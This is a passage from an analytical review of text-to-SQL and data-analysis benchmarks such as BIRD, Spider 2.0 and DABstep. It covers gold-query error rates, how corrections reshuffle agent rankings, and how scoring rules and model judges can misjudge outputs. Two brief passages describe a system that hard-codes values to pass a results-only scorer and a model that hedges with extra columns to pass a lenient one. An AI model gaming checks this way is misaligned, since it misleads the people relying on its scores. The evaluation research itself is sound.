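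Some of these errors are debatable. The gold query for the K-12 question follows the note, which the model also sees, so a model is marked correct for following the note and wrong for correcting it. The same problem affects a group of medical questions whose notes say to calculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives an age one year too high for anyone whose birthday is still to come. Jin and colleagues count this as an error because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines age as completed years. An auditor who checked only whether the gold query follows the question and the notes would find no error.

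Jin and colleagues also had to correct their own understanding of what counts as finishing a Formula 1 race. In their preprint, they counted drivers listed as one or more laps behind the leader as finishers, and marked five gold queries as wrong for leaving those drivers out. In the published version, they apply a stricter rule, under which a driver must complete at least 90% of the winner's distance.

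### Scoring 16 agents again

To find out whether the errors affect rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 examples at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set and corrected the 48 that had errors. They changed the gold query in 41 examples, the question in 19 and the notes in 17.

In six examples they also changed the data, because a wrong query happened to return the right output. One of these questions asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. Its gold query sorts lap times stored as text, which puts "11:00" before "2:05", so an eleven-minute lap would never come out as the slowest. The data had no such lap, so they added one, creating a counterexample database by hand.

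They then ran 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on the original and the corrected questions. The average score rose from 62.4% to 70.5%, with 12 agents scoring higher and four scoring lower. The table shows six of them, with ranks in brackets. The last column comes from an extra test in which people corrected only the gold queries and left the questions, notes and data unchanged.

| Agent | Original | Everything corrected | Only gold queries corrected |
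|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73 (1) | 71 (7) | 69 (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71 (2) | 69 (11) | 71 (7) |
| GSR | 66 (4) | 68 (13) | 75 (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64 (6) | 81 (1) | 75 (3) |
| CHESS | 62 (7) | 81 (1) | 80 (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58 (14) | 75 (5) | 70 (10) |

CHESS had lost many points to false rejections. On 12 questions, it went from fail to pass when only the gold query changed. In five of these, the annotator had left `DISTINCT` out of a count, much like query B in the shop example. SFT CodeS-15B, whose score fell from 56% to 52%, had made the same mistake as the annotator on two of these questions, so the original benchmark had marked its answers correct.

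Systems can score well on a benchmark even when many of its examples contain errors. Contextual-SQL passed 73 of the original questions, but only 52 of the 100 were free of faults, so at least 21 of its passes came on examples that the experts later corrected. In some cases the fault probably made no difference to the output, and in others the agent must have interpreted an unclear question the same way as the annotator or made the same mistake.

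Jin and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks and n is the number of agents. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Between the original and the corrected versions of the 100 questions, the squared differences add up to 461 (tied agents share the average of their places), which gives 0.32. The agents' order on the original 100 questions correlated at 0.85 with their order on the full development set, so the sample itself was not unusual. Using only the corrected gold queries, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.40 with the original order. The rewritten questions therefore explain only a small part of the reshuffle.

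### What 100 questions can show

A random sample of 100 questions is large enough to show that errors are common. If 48 of the 100 have faults, the share in the whole development set is probably between 38% and 58%. The rise in CHESS's score is also too large to be chance. Its score rose 19 points on the sample, which corresponds to a gain of between 8 and 30 points on the full set, and it came first or tied for first under every correction method the researchers tried.

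The exact ranks are much less certain. On the corrected questions, eight agents scored between 68% and 71%, taking every place from 7th to 13th. GSR fell nine places, but three more right answers would have tied it with the agent in 7th. When only the gold queries changed, GSR finished joint third. The correlation of 0.32 is also uncertain because it is based on only 16 agents, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7.

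An agent's score also varies somewhat between runs. The corrections moved 26 of CHESS's answers from fail to pass and four from pass to fail, a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19 points. It lost the other three points on uncorrected questions, probably because it wrote different queries the second time.

MAC-SQL ran on GPT-4o in the 2026 test and moved up after the gold queries were corrected, but it dropped in an earlier, smaller test. In *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues (2024) worked with the Swedish bank SEB to examine BIRD's 106 questions about a bank's data. MAC-SQL had the best score on the original questions but tied for the worst after they corrected the gold queries. GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt then beat both MAC-SQL and DIN-SQL, two elaborate methods built on the same model. Both studies found that wrong gold queries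 can change which system looks best, but neither ranking is a reliable basis for a company's choice between two mid-ranked agents.

### Why audits of BIRD disagree

Published error rates for BIRD range from 7% to 53%. The lowest comes from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *NL2SQL-BUGs*, who found 106 wrong gold queries in the development set, or 6.91%. Arcwise's experts found errors in 161 of the 498 Mini-Dev examples, or 32.3%. (An earlier paper by Jin's team, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, gives Arcwise's rate as 36.1%, but its count of 102 additional errors fits only the lower figure.)

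| Audit | Examples | With errors | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | full development set | 6.91% | gold query doesn't match the question |
| Arcwise | Mini-Dev, 498 | 32.3% | faults in the question, notes or gold query |
| Wretblad and colleagues | bank questions, 106 | 49% | wrong gold query, vague wording, spelling |
| Jin and colleagues | Mini-Dev, 498 | 52.8% | faults in the question, notes or gold query, including ambiguity |

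The choice of examples explains little of the gap between 6.91% and 52.8%. Jin and colleagues found faults in 48% of their random sample from the full development set, which Liu and colleagues also examined, so Mini-Dev is not much worse than the rest. The error rate seems to vary with the subject of the database. Wretblad and colleagues found one wrong gold query among 20 questions about superheroes and eight among 20 about Californian schools, though these samples are very small.

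Whether ambiguity counts as a fault makes a larger difference. Of the 263 faulty examples in Mini-Dev, 78 have an ambiguous question or an unstated format. The other 185 make up 37% of the set, so an auditor who ignored ambiguity would get a rate between 37% and 53%, depending on how many of the 78 also have other faults. For the bank questions, the definition of a fault matters even more, because Wretblad and colleagues also counted spelling mistakes, clumsy grammar and wrong capital letters. Only 22 of the 106 examples, about 21%, had a wrong gold query.

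The remaining difference comes mostly from how thoroughly the auditors checked. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each question, the schema and the gold query, then checked the errors it flagged by hand. This works for errors that can be found by reading the question and query, such as when a question asks for superheroes' full names and the gold query returns their aliases. But GPT-4o ran no queries, and the most common errors in Jin and colleagues' later audit are hard to find without looking at the data. In the database of Californian schools, for example, the annotators had labelled one column "unuseful". Jin and colleagues found from its values that it separates schools from school districts, so several gold queries about schools should have filtered on it.

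GPT-4o also had trouble with `DISTINCT`. Liu and colleagues built a test set of generated queries with known faults, and GPT-4o flagged 85% of the wrong ones, but when the fault was a missing or needless `DISTINCT`, it named that fault only 7% of the time. The wrong queries in the test set had returned a different output from the gold query on the benchmark's data, which probably made them easier to spot than a plausible mistake by a careful annotator. The 106 errors include only those that GPT-4o flagged and the researchers then confirmed, so 6.91% is best read as a minimum.

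The share of wrong gold queries is more useful for judging a leaderboard than the share of examples with any fault, because a spelling mistake rarely changes which answers pass. Estimates from the audits range from roughly 20% to 40%. The low end is the rate for the bank questions. The high end comes from the 41 gold queries that Jin and colleagues changed in their sample of 100, and it is probably a little too high, since some of those changes may only have matched the query to a reworded question.

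### Data that changes and databases that differ

A gold answer that was right when the annotator wrote it can also be wrong a year later. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* examines 32 answers that did not match the stored results in Spider 2.0-Snow. The company, which was evaluating a system on the benchmark, traced 28 of the mismatches to the benchmark and four to the queries.

It attributed 20 of the 28 cases to changing data. The owners of many of the databases keep updating them, while the stored answers date from an unknown time. One count of users has gone from 465 to 467, and a home price figure from 6.55 to 6.8. Other datasets keep only recent records, so a query about an older period now returns nothing. A correct query fails in all these cases because the scorer compares its output with a saved table. Running the gold query again on the current data would fix many of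 these cases, but not those in which the data has disappeared.

Five more cases come from differences between database products. Snowflake hosts all 547 tasks in this version, but the annotators wrote many of the queries for BigQuery, Google's database. One question needs a function that calculates the statistical significance of a correlation, which was available to BigQuery users but is missing from Snowflake. In the last three cases, the owners had withdrawn the data, so no system could answer the questions.

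Emergence AI has an interest in this result, because every failure it attributes to the benchmark makes its own system look better. If the evaluation covered all 547 tasks, 32 mismatches mean a score of about 94%, and excusing 28 of them raises it above 99%. The company published a list of all 32 cases, but it describes each in only a few words, and some of the labels look generous to its system. In one case labeled "data drift", the system returned the same rows in a different order, which could just as well have been caused by a missing sort in the query or an overly strict scorer. The gold queries for most of the tasks aren't public, so outsiders can't rerun them to check the claim. The withdrawn datasets and missing functions are easier to confirm, and they are enough to show that no system can get a perfect score on the current benchmark.

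In one of the four failures that the company accepted as its system's own, the system had written values directly into the query without looking them up. The official scorer compares only results, so a query like that can pass. Emergence AI's modified benchmark, Spider2-E, rejects hard-coded answers and drops the 23 tasks with changing or missing data, leaving 524 tasks.

Emergence AI also counted ambiguities and found 10 to 12 in the average question. For example, one question is about the number of days between each customer's first visit and first purchase, and the answer depends on which date column and time zone the query uses and on what counts as a visit. Jin and colleagues found ambiguity in only 15% of the Spider 2.0-Snow examples they examined. They counted an example as ambiguous only if it had several reasonable readings that gave different results on the actual data, or if the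 output format was unclear. Almost every question would count as ambiguous under Emergence AI's looser definition, so an ambiguity rate means little without the auditor's definition.

### What the maintainers have corrected

BIRD's maintainers began asking users to report wrong gold queries in June 2023. That September, they announced on their site, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that they had checked every example in the development set and released a cleaner version. GPT-4's score rose from 46.35% to 49.15% and ChatGPT's from 37.22% to 42.24%, with no change to either model. In June 2024, the maintainers selected Mini-Dev from the development set and described its examples as high-quality. Arcwise found errors in about a third of the Mini-Dev examples, and Jin and colleagues found errors in about half.

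According to the dataset card for BIRD (2025), a larger revision in November 2025 reworded ambiguous questions, revised the notes and corrected gold queries throughout the development set. The 52.8% rate applies to the older version. The maintainers also plan a leaderboard section where a model can ask for clarification before it answers, which would suit questions that have no single right reading. Jin and colleagues have released their own two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, one that corrects only the gold queries and one that also resolves the ambiguities. BIRD's official ranking uses a hidden test set, which outsiders can't audit.

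The maintainers of Spider 2.0 first tried to fix only the questions. In July 2025 they rewrote 71 of the 121 questions that have public gold queries. The rate of faulty examples fell only from 66.1% to 62.8%, which is why the two papers by Jin's team give different figures. The rewriting also added errors to six examples. One question asked for the percentage of motorcycle accident deaths among riders with and without helmets, and the new wording says to divide deaths by collisions. A collision can kill more than one person, so the result could exceed 100%.

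On 29 October 2025, Lei and colleagues repaired the scoring scripts and updated the affected leaderboard entries. The gold queries also changed that day. Jin and colleagues had audited the August version, so their 62.8% figure doesn't apply to the current one.

Scores on both leaderboards are now high. Thinking Machines reports a top score of 82% on BIRD. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the three best entries at the end of May 2026 scored 90.31%, 86.28% and 84.10%, though Lei and colleagues warn that scores may still shift slightly as they check the scoring. The gap between first and second place is 22 of 547 tasks, fewer than the 28 failures that Emergence AI attributes to the benchmark, so the order at the top could depend on which reference answers were out of date when each system ran.

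## Rules for comparing the outputs of SQL and Python code

Even when the gold query is correct, the scoring rules must specify which differences between two outputs to ignore, and that choice can change a study's result. In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) tested ways of giving a model a company's documentation, using DABstep, a data-analysis benchmark built by the payments company Adyen and the AI company Hugging Face. In a 12-task pilot, Ye's preferred method came out significantly ahead under Ye's own scoring script, which was stricter than the benchmark's, but not under the official rules.

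### Which differences matter to a business

Two outputs can contain the same information but differ in many small ways. Most of these differences are harmless in some settings but cause problems in others.

| Difference | Harmless when | A problem when |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | someone scans a list of customers | someone takes the top row as the best customer |
| Column order | a person reads the headings | a program reads columns by position |
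| Column names | the output is a single figure | gross and net sales stand side by side |
| Repeated rows | someone looks up a name | someone counts the rows or adds them up |
| Missing values | the field is optional, like a note | an average treats a blank as zero |
| Rounding | revenue is off by a cent | someone multiplies a rounded unit price by a million |
| Dates | only the format differs | a different time zone moves late sales into the next day |
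| Units | a label shows the unit | a reader takes thousands of euros for euros |

Scorers have different rules for repeated rows and row order, even when they give the score the same name. *ROSE* (2026) defines execution accuracy as equality of bags, so repeated rows count, while BIRD's scorer compares sets and ignores repeats. *LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues, 2025), which uses aircraft maintenance records, also requires the rows to be in the same order. Two papers' execution accuracies are therefore comparable only if their rules match.

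Comparing numbers requires a tolerance for rounding differences, but no single tolerance suits every figure. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (Martín-Abellán and Kröll, 2026) accepts numbers that differ by up to 0.01. That is one cent for an amount in euros, but it would also accept a refund rate of 0.031 when the correct rate is 0.024, which is almost a third too high. A relative tolerance can be too loose for large amounts, since 0.1% of 50 million euros is 50,000 euros. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) gives a tolerance of 0.0001 in its description of the scorer but 0.01 in its pseudocode, so the wrong refund rate would fail under the first and pass under the second.

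DABstep's scorer strips currency symbols and thousands separators, so "$1,234.56" becomes 1234.56. This lets correct answers in an unexpected format pass, but the right number in the wrong currency would pass too. For text, the scorer accepts answers more than 95% similar to the reference. This allows for typing mistakes, but a wrong product code could also pass, because a 25-character code with one wrong character is 96% similar to the correct one.

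### Whether an extra column is an error

Spider 2.0's scoring scripts would accept query C despite its extra column, but Lee's rule would fail it. The evaluation of AgentNLQ, a system that turns questions into queries, also accepts extra data, while the benchmark WarehouseReliabilityBench rejects extra columns.

An extra column can make an answer more useful. If a manager asks which shop sold the most, the gold query may return only the shop's name, while a model may add the sales figure. Martín-Abellán and Kröll accept extra columns for this reason.

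Accepting extra columns risks a program reading the wrong column and reporting 150 customers. It also lets a model hedge. For example, a model could return the numbers of paying customers, all customers and orders in separate columns. A lenient scorer would find the gold value in one of them and pass the query, but the manager would still have to guess which figure was the answer.

Martín-Abellán and Kröll tested their system on 49 questions about an industrial company's electricity meters, with five runs per configuration, and report scores under three rules. The strict rule requires the same columns in the same order, the middle rule allows any column order, and the lenient rule also allows extra columns. An output with the wrong number of rows fails all three. Query C fails the strict and middle rules but passes the lenient one.

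| Configuration | Strict, % | Any column order, % | Extra columns allowed, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, one agent with retries | 26.5 | 28.2 | 36.3 |
| Small model, several agents, all features | 32.2 | 33.9 | 42.4 |
| Large model, one agent | 36.7 | 37.1 | 54.7 |
| Large model, several agents with a knowledge base | 38.0 | 38.8 | 54.3 |

Column order makes little difference here, but allowing extra columns adds about 8 points to the small model's score and 16 to 18 to the large one's. The single-agent large model beats the best small configuration by only 4.5 points under the strict rule, but by 12.3 under the lenient rule. The choice of rule could affect what a company buys, because the small model runs on the company's own hardware, which keeps customers' data private.

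The choice of rule also changes which large-model configuration ranks first, but this means little because the lead under the lenient rule is 0.4 points, or one answer out of 245.

The lenient rule ignores column names and tries every combination of columns, so it would pass a table that swaps the revenue and cost labels, as long as the numbers matched.

### Partial credit for partly right tables

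All three of these rules give a query either a pass or a fail. Sutanto and colleagues proposed Soft Execution F1, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for how much the two outputs overlap. Let G be the gold table, with M rows and N columns, and H the generated table, with S rows and T columns. The method compares every gold column n with every generated column t:

$$p_{n,t}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbb{1}[H_{s,t}\in G_{:,n}],\qquad r_{n,t}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[G_{m,n}\in H_{:,t}],\qquad f_{n,t}=\frac{2\,p_{n,t}\,r_{n,t}}{p_{n,t}+r_{n,t}}$$

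Here p is the share of the generated column's values that occur in the gold column, and r is the share of the gold column's values that occur in the generated one. Each column then keeps the score of its best match, and the method averages over columns:

$$P=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_n f_{n,t},\qquad R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_t f_{n,t},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For query C, the gold table has one column containing 2, and the generated table has two, containing 2 and 150. The column with 2 matches perfectly and scores 1, and the column with 150 matches nothing and scores 0. P is therefore 1/2, R is 1, and

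$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1}\approx 0.67$$

Sutanto and colleagues give the example of a query that returns four of the gold query's five rows. If all the values are different, p is 1 and r is 0.8, so the query scores 0.89, compared with 0 under execution accuracy. They argue that a language model often turns the table into a written answer and can tolerate such small discrepancies. That seems too generous, because the model receives only the four rows, with nothing to indicate that one is missing.

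Partial credit also doesn't account for which cell matters. A manager might use a table of ten shops, with their names, order counts and revenue, to decide whether to close one of them. If the generated table has that shop's revenue wrong by a factor of ten and everything else right, two columns score 1 and the revenue column scores 0.9, so the table scores 0.97.

The formula only checks whether a value occurs somewhere in the matching column, so a generated table that swaps the revenues of two shops still gets a perfect score of 1. Repeating every row doesn't lower the score either. When the answer is a single number, as in many business questions, a wrong figure gets no partial credit, so returning 3 customers instead of 2 scores 0.

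Soft Execution F1 can help a developer tell whether a failed query was nearly right or completely wrong, but it is a poor basis for deciding which numbers may go into a report.

### Comparing the structure of queries

Another way to avoid these problems is to compare the code itself after removing differences in style. Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) do this in *ETM* with a program called Enhanced Tree Match. It parses each query into a tree of its parts, rewrites both trees into a standard form and passes the generated query only if the trees are then the same.

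Some rewriting rules always apply, such as ignoring capitalization and the order of conditions around an `AND`. Others depend on the database's schema. For example, the program treats `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(customer)` as equal only if the schema forbids missing values in the `customer` column. It ignores `DISTINCT` on a column only if the schema requires the column's values to be unique.

Ascoli and colleagues applied Enhanced Tree Match to the output of nine systems on Spider and BIRD. They report false acceptance rates of 10% to 23% for execution accuracy, and false rejection rates of up to 28.9% for Spider's clause-based exact match. Enhanced Tree Match had false acceptance rates of at most 0.3% and false rejection rates of at most 2.7%. But they developed its rules by studying mismatches in these systems' output, so its error rates could be higher for a new system with a different style.

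The method rejects the shop's query B because counting rows and counting distinct customers give different trees. Execution accuracy wrongly accepts that query. The method also rejects query C for its extra column. But it would reject query A, which is correct, because none of the published rules covers moving `DISTINCT` into a subquery.

One of the rules is unsafe for business data because it treats two ways of finding customers who have never ordered as equivalent. The first joins customers to orders and keeps the customers without a match. The second selects customers whose number is `NOT IN` the orders table. If even one order has no customer number, the second returns nobody, because SQL treats the missing number as a possible match for every customer.

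Scores under Enhanced Tree Match are much lower than execution accuracy, and they change the ranking. On BIRD, SuperSQL leads CodeS-15B by 52.1% to 51.6% on execution accuracy but trails it by 33.1% to 36.2% on Enhanced Tree Match. Part of the drop comes from queries that are correct only under certain conditions, such as a column having no missing values. The current data may meet those conditions even if the schema doesn't guarantee them. In a warehouse whose schema declares few such rules, the method would reject many queries that return correct results on its data.

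### Python results

Python output can differ in more ways than SQL output. In pandas, the result is usually a data frame, a table with row labels (the index) alongside its columns. When code groups sales by region, pandas by default puts the region names in the index, so a scorer that compares only the columns will treat the region column as missing.

SQL and pandas also treat missing values differently. SQL's `GROUP BY` puts sales without a region in their own group, while pandas drops them by default. In a join, pandas matches missing customer numbers with each other, and SQL doesn't. If 40 orders and 3 customer records lack a customer number, the pandas join adds 120 rows of false matches.

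To compare the two languages in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026) exported BIRD's databases to files and produced a pandas version of each of the 1,534 gold queries in the development set. Language models drafted the code, and reviewers revised 370 cases by hand, often because of data types, missing values or the order of tied rows.

Hu and colleagues also corrected 259 of the SQL gold queries, or 17%. Jin and colleagues had changed 41 in a sample of 100. Hu and colleagues' figure may be lower because they accepted 1,193 gold queries automatically when three language models agreed. If the models made the same mistake as the annotator, no expert reviewed the query.

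Hu and colleagues replaced the test for equal outputs with a model judge, which decides whether the generated result and the reference result mean the same thing, regardless of format. Three experts checked 600 of these cases. Hu and colleagues describe the judge's verdicts as consistent with the experts', but give no agreement rate with this statement. An agreement rate would matter here because some of the differences they measured are tiny.

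| Model | Python, % | SQL, % | Python with clarifications, % | SQL with clarifications, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 7B | 53.19 | 61.22 | 71.19 | 71.38 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 60.10 | 61.80 | 72.49 | 72.75 |
| Qwen3-Max | 63.43 | 63.10 | 73.21 | 80.05 |

Qwen3-Max's lead in Python is 5 questions out of 1,534, and a 1% error rate in the judge's verdicts would affect about 15. The gap for the smallest model is much larger and probably real. Python code has to spell out steps that a database handles automatically, and mistakes in this kind of logic made up 17.5% of the Python errors, compared with 0.3% of the SQL errors.

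For the last two columns, each model first asked about anything unclear in the question, and another model, which could see the gold SQL query, answered in plain language. Hu and colleagues conclude that Python matches SQL once the missing information is supplied. This holds for the two smaller models, but Qwen3-Max scored almost 7 points higher in SQL. Qwen3-Max also answered the models' questions, and basing those answers on gold SQL may have favoured that language. A company's staff would have no gold query to draw on, so the gains from clarification are probably close to a best case.

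### Charts, explanations and statistical estimates

Analytical code often also draws a chart or writes a summary. In 2024, *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLM Generated Code for Exploratory Visual Analysis* divided such code into six components: setup, choosing or creating columns, data operations, statistical models, the chart's specification and the written summary. It also proposed four kinds of evaluation. Functional tests check whether the code runs and gives the expected result, semantic tests check whether it matches what the analyst meant, and contextual tests check whether it suits the subject. The fourth kind checks whether it fits the analyst's preferences, such as a preference for one type of chart over another.

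The framework came from only ten examples and doesn't produce a score, but its main example illustrates the problem well. A user asked which decks the *Titanic*'s passenger classes were on. The data has no deck column, so the model took the first letter of each cabin number, drew a heatmap and wrote in the caption that third class was concentrated on the lower decks. Most third-class passengers in this dataset have no recorded cabin, and the pandas code drops them without warning. The code runs and the chart matches the table behind it, but the caption describes all of third class when the chart includes only a small share of it.

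Scorers can check the table behind a chart as they would any other output, but they can't check whether the chart is readable or misleading. Martín-Abellán and Kröll had a vision model and human experts rate charts from 1 to 5 on how faithfully they showed the data. For charts made with the large language model, the vision model's average rating was 4.05 for the single agent with retries and 3.97 for the full multi-agent system. The experts' averages were 3.27 and 4.29. Each expert average covers only 6 to 10 charts, so the experts' preference for the multi-agent system may be due to chance, but the vision model's ratings alone would be a weak reason to choose either system.

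Written explanations are even harder to score, because the experts may not agree with each other. When they rated whether each explanation was faithful to the query's output, Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.04 to 0.11. This may be partly because most explanations got high marks, averaging 4.4 to 4.6 out of 5, and kappa can be close to zero when nearly all the ratings are the same. Either way, these ratings are little help in judging which system explains its results better.

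The US research firm Mathematica built a 35-question test of statistical estimates using microdata from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. Dotter and Shao (2026), in *Trusting your LLM*, say it tests skills that most benchmarks leave out, such as applying survey weights. A weight is the number of people a respondent represents. If an employed respondent represents 50 people and an unemployed one represents 150, the employment rate is 25%, but code that ignores the weights returns 50%, which is wrong but plausible.

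In an article with the same title, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) report that models that could run code answered 75% to 92% of the descriptive questions correctly. Scores varied more on causal questions, which ask what effect one thing has on another, and ChatGPT 5.1 got all of those right. Models without access to the data made large errors. They don't say how close an estimate had to be to count as right, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Estimating an unemployment rate of 4.1% as 4.3%, for example, might be close enough for a briefing but far too inaccurate for allocating funds.

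Competent analysts can reach different estimates for the same causal question because they make different choices, such as which characteristics to hold constant. Mathematica compared the models' outputs with validated estimates, so a defensible analysis with a different result could count as an error.

### When more than one analysis is defensible

DABstep mostly avoids this problem by leaving out open-ended work. Egg and colleagues wanted a score that didn't depend on a model judge, so every task has one right answer, which is a number, a short text or a list. Each question specifies the answer's format, such as the number of decimal places. In a check on 75 answers, the scorer agreed with human annotators every time, which is compatible with an error rate of about 4%. The annotators judged the answers against the stored references, so the check did little to test whether those references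 were right.

Even these questions can have more than one reading. Ye rewrote the benchmark's manual as a set of definitions and marked seven places where it was ambiguous. For example, in the manual, a missing value in a fee rule means the rule applies to everything, but in the data, some of these fields contain an empty list instead. Ye reasonably assumed that an empty list means the same thing, though an analyst could also read it as "applies to nothing". The scorer accepts only the answer that follows from one reading.

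Scores on DABstep have risen quickly. The best model in Egg and colleagues' tests in early 2025, o4-mini, got 14.55% of the hard tasks right. According to Ye, the top two entries on the validated leaderboard now score 89.95% and 87.57%, far above the 50.79% that *Data Agents* (2026) presents as the best result. Ye also cites a report by the database company MotherDuck of 418 right answers to 419 held-out questions. With Ye's definitions, GPT-5.6 Sol got 77.4% of the hard tasks right. Ye had to reconstruct the hidden answers to calculate that figure, and for another model the reconstruction gave a score 5.7 points above the official one.

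These numbers are weaker evidence about data analysis in general than they seem. The 378 hard tasks are variations on 23 core questions, with different merchants, months or thresholds, so one well-written function can solve a whole group. Ye reports that the leading system's developers tested such helper functions against the benchmark's gold answers, which the rules allow. Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* no longer accepts new entries for validation and announces a second version of the benchmark.

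Each task in the Data Agent Benchmark, a separate test despite the similar name, uses at least two database systems whose records don't match neatly, according to *Evals for Data Agents*. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) reports a score of 94.67% on this benchmark, compared with 55.51% for a reference agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. That score weights each dataset equally. The same system scored 95.56% when each attempt was weighted equally, with 258 of 270 correct. Scores on DA-Code, a set of 500 data-science tasks, were much lower in 2025, when Google Research's *DS-STAR* reached 38.5%.

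To handle questions with several good answers, Martín-Abellán and Kröll instead had pairs of experts review queries that had failed even the lenient rule and judge whether any were equally acceptable interpretations of the question. For the large model with one agent and retries, both experts accepted 9 of 24 queries. When one expert's approval was enough, acceptance rose to between 70% and 100%, depending on the configuration. The experts evidently disagreed about what counts as a reasonable answer, so a company using this method would also have to decide whose interpretation to accept.

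## Experiments that compare measures with expert judgement

In Martín-Abellán and Kröll's study, the experts often disagreed about which answers to accept. Researchers who use expert opinion to test a scoring method face the same problem. They also have to decide what information to give the experts and the model judges, which written rules to set for them and which verdicts to allow. These decisions can change a reported accuracy by tens of percentage points.

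### What the judge is given

A model judge can catch only the errors that are visible in its input. *AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-4o the outputs of the gold query and the generated query, each cut off after 500 characters, but not the question or the code. For the shop's November question, both outputs are 2, so query B passes even though it counts orders instead of customers.

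*FlinkEval* (Gliozzo, Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues, 2026) adds the question, the table definitions and the code of both queries to the judge's input. A judge with this information can detect that query B counts rows, and it can detect a missing refund rule because the gold query filters on paid orders.

Companies rarely have a gold query for a question that a manager has just typed. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) presents a reference-free judge for this situation. The judge gets the question, the text-to-SQL system's fuller rewording of it, the generated SQL and a list of company rules. It doesn't get the schema, so it has to assume that every table and column in the query exists. It lists the columns, calculations, filters and groupings that the question requires, lists those in the SQL, and compares the two lists.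 For query B, the first list would have a count of distinct customers and the second a count of rows.

The company rules can list filters as harmless, so that a query isn't penalised for excluding deleted records, for example. But listing a filter doesn't require queries to use it. If the shop listed "status is paid", the gold query would pass, and so could a query that counts refunded orders, because the manager's question doesn't mention refunds. The judge could enforce the paid-only rule if the reworded question included it, but the system under test writes that rewording.

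The judge in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) also works without a gold query, and gets a preview of the result rows. The preview helps it catch empty results or absurd values, but a wrong count of 3 customers looks as plausible as the correct count of 2. The system under test has its own checker, a smaller model that gets the same evidence as the judge, and the system rewrites any query the checker rejects. This probably raises the system's score, since the checker and the judge look for the same kinds of fault.

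### Written rules and verdict scales

Judges also need rules for borderline cases, and *ROSE* gives them several pages of instructions. For "how many" questions, repeated rows and missing values must not affect the count, but a list of names may contain repeats. If two products tie for the highest price, a query may return one or both.

Some of these rules suit a benchmark better than a company. Under the rules, "after 2023" includes 2023, but a manager asking for customers who joined after 2023 probably means from 2024 onwards. For "total revenue this year", the judge may accept either net payments or gross orders because the question is considered ambiguous. A finance department usually has one official definition, which the judge would need in the notes that accompany the question.

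Verdict scales range from a plain yes or no to a score out of 100. Arif and Singh's judge chooses between "correct", "likely correct", "potentially incorrect" and "incorrect", and reports its confidence. The score is

$$\Phi = \frac{B}{10} \times 100 \times \Gamma$$

where B adds up points for the filters and the verdict, plus an optional bonus for leniency, and Γ is a multiplier based on the confidence. With a B of 8 and a Γ of 1, a query scores 80, and so does a query with a B of 10 and a Γ of 0.8. The first has a probable fault and the second may have none, so a company that tracks only the total can't tell which kind of problem it has.

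### How researchers collect expert labels

*Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) describes an unusually careful check of its benchmark's examples. Three doctoral students and two people who had worked with SQL in production first spent an hour on ten practice examples to agree on what each checklist item meant. All five then assessed the same 250 examples independently, without seeing any automated verdict. The same precautions would suit a test of model judges.

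Most tests of model judges use fewer people. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-SQL-Solver*, had at least three SQL experts label each pair of queries as equivalent or not, and took the majority view. An expert needed about ten minutes per pair, which helps explain why the experts labelled only 70 pairs. In one pair, both queries look up an airport's location, but one searches for "Alton" among airport names and the other among airport codes. Two experts said the queries were not equivalent, while the third said they were because both try to find the place called Alton.

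Other researchers leave out cases where the experts have no clear preference. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that a model judge agreed with Amazon data engineers in 83% of the cases where the engineers clearly preferred one of two systems. The engineers preferred the new system on 70% of questions and the other on 10%, so the 83% excludes the remaining fifth. The model judge preferred the new system on 80% of questions and the other on 16%, so it picked a winner on most of the questions where the engineers didn't.

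### LLM-SQL-Solver

Zhao and colleagues wrote two prompts for comparing a generated query with a gold query. With the first, the model checks whether the queries are strictly equivalent by making up a small database, working out what each query would return, then changing some rows and trying again. For query B, giving Ana a second paid order would produce a counterexample.

The method resembles SpotIt's, but the model predicts the queries' results without running them. GPT-3.5 often predicted the wrong results on its own made-up data, or labelled two identical outputs as different. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o correctly classified 89% of 232 equivalent pairs and 85% of 180 non-equivalent ones, compared with 87% and 47% for GPT-3.5. All 180 non-equivalent pairs had already returned different outputs on Spider's databases, so execution accuracy would have rejected them all.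 The test therefore doesn't show whether a model can find the errors that execution accuracy misses.

With the second prompt, the model explains both queries and then decides whether their logic differs significantly. The goal is to accept queries that give the user the same practical information. One worked example treats a query for players' country of birth as equivalent to a query for their city of birth, because both are about where someone was born. That standard would be far too lenient for a report on sales by country.

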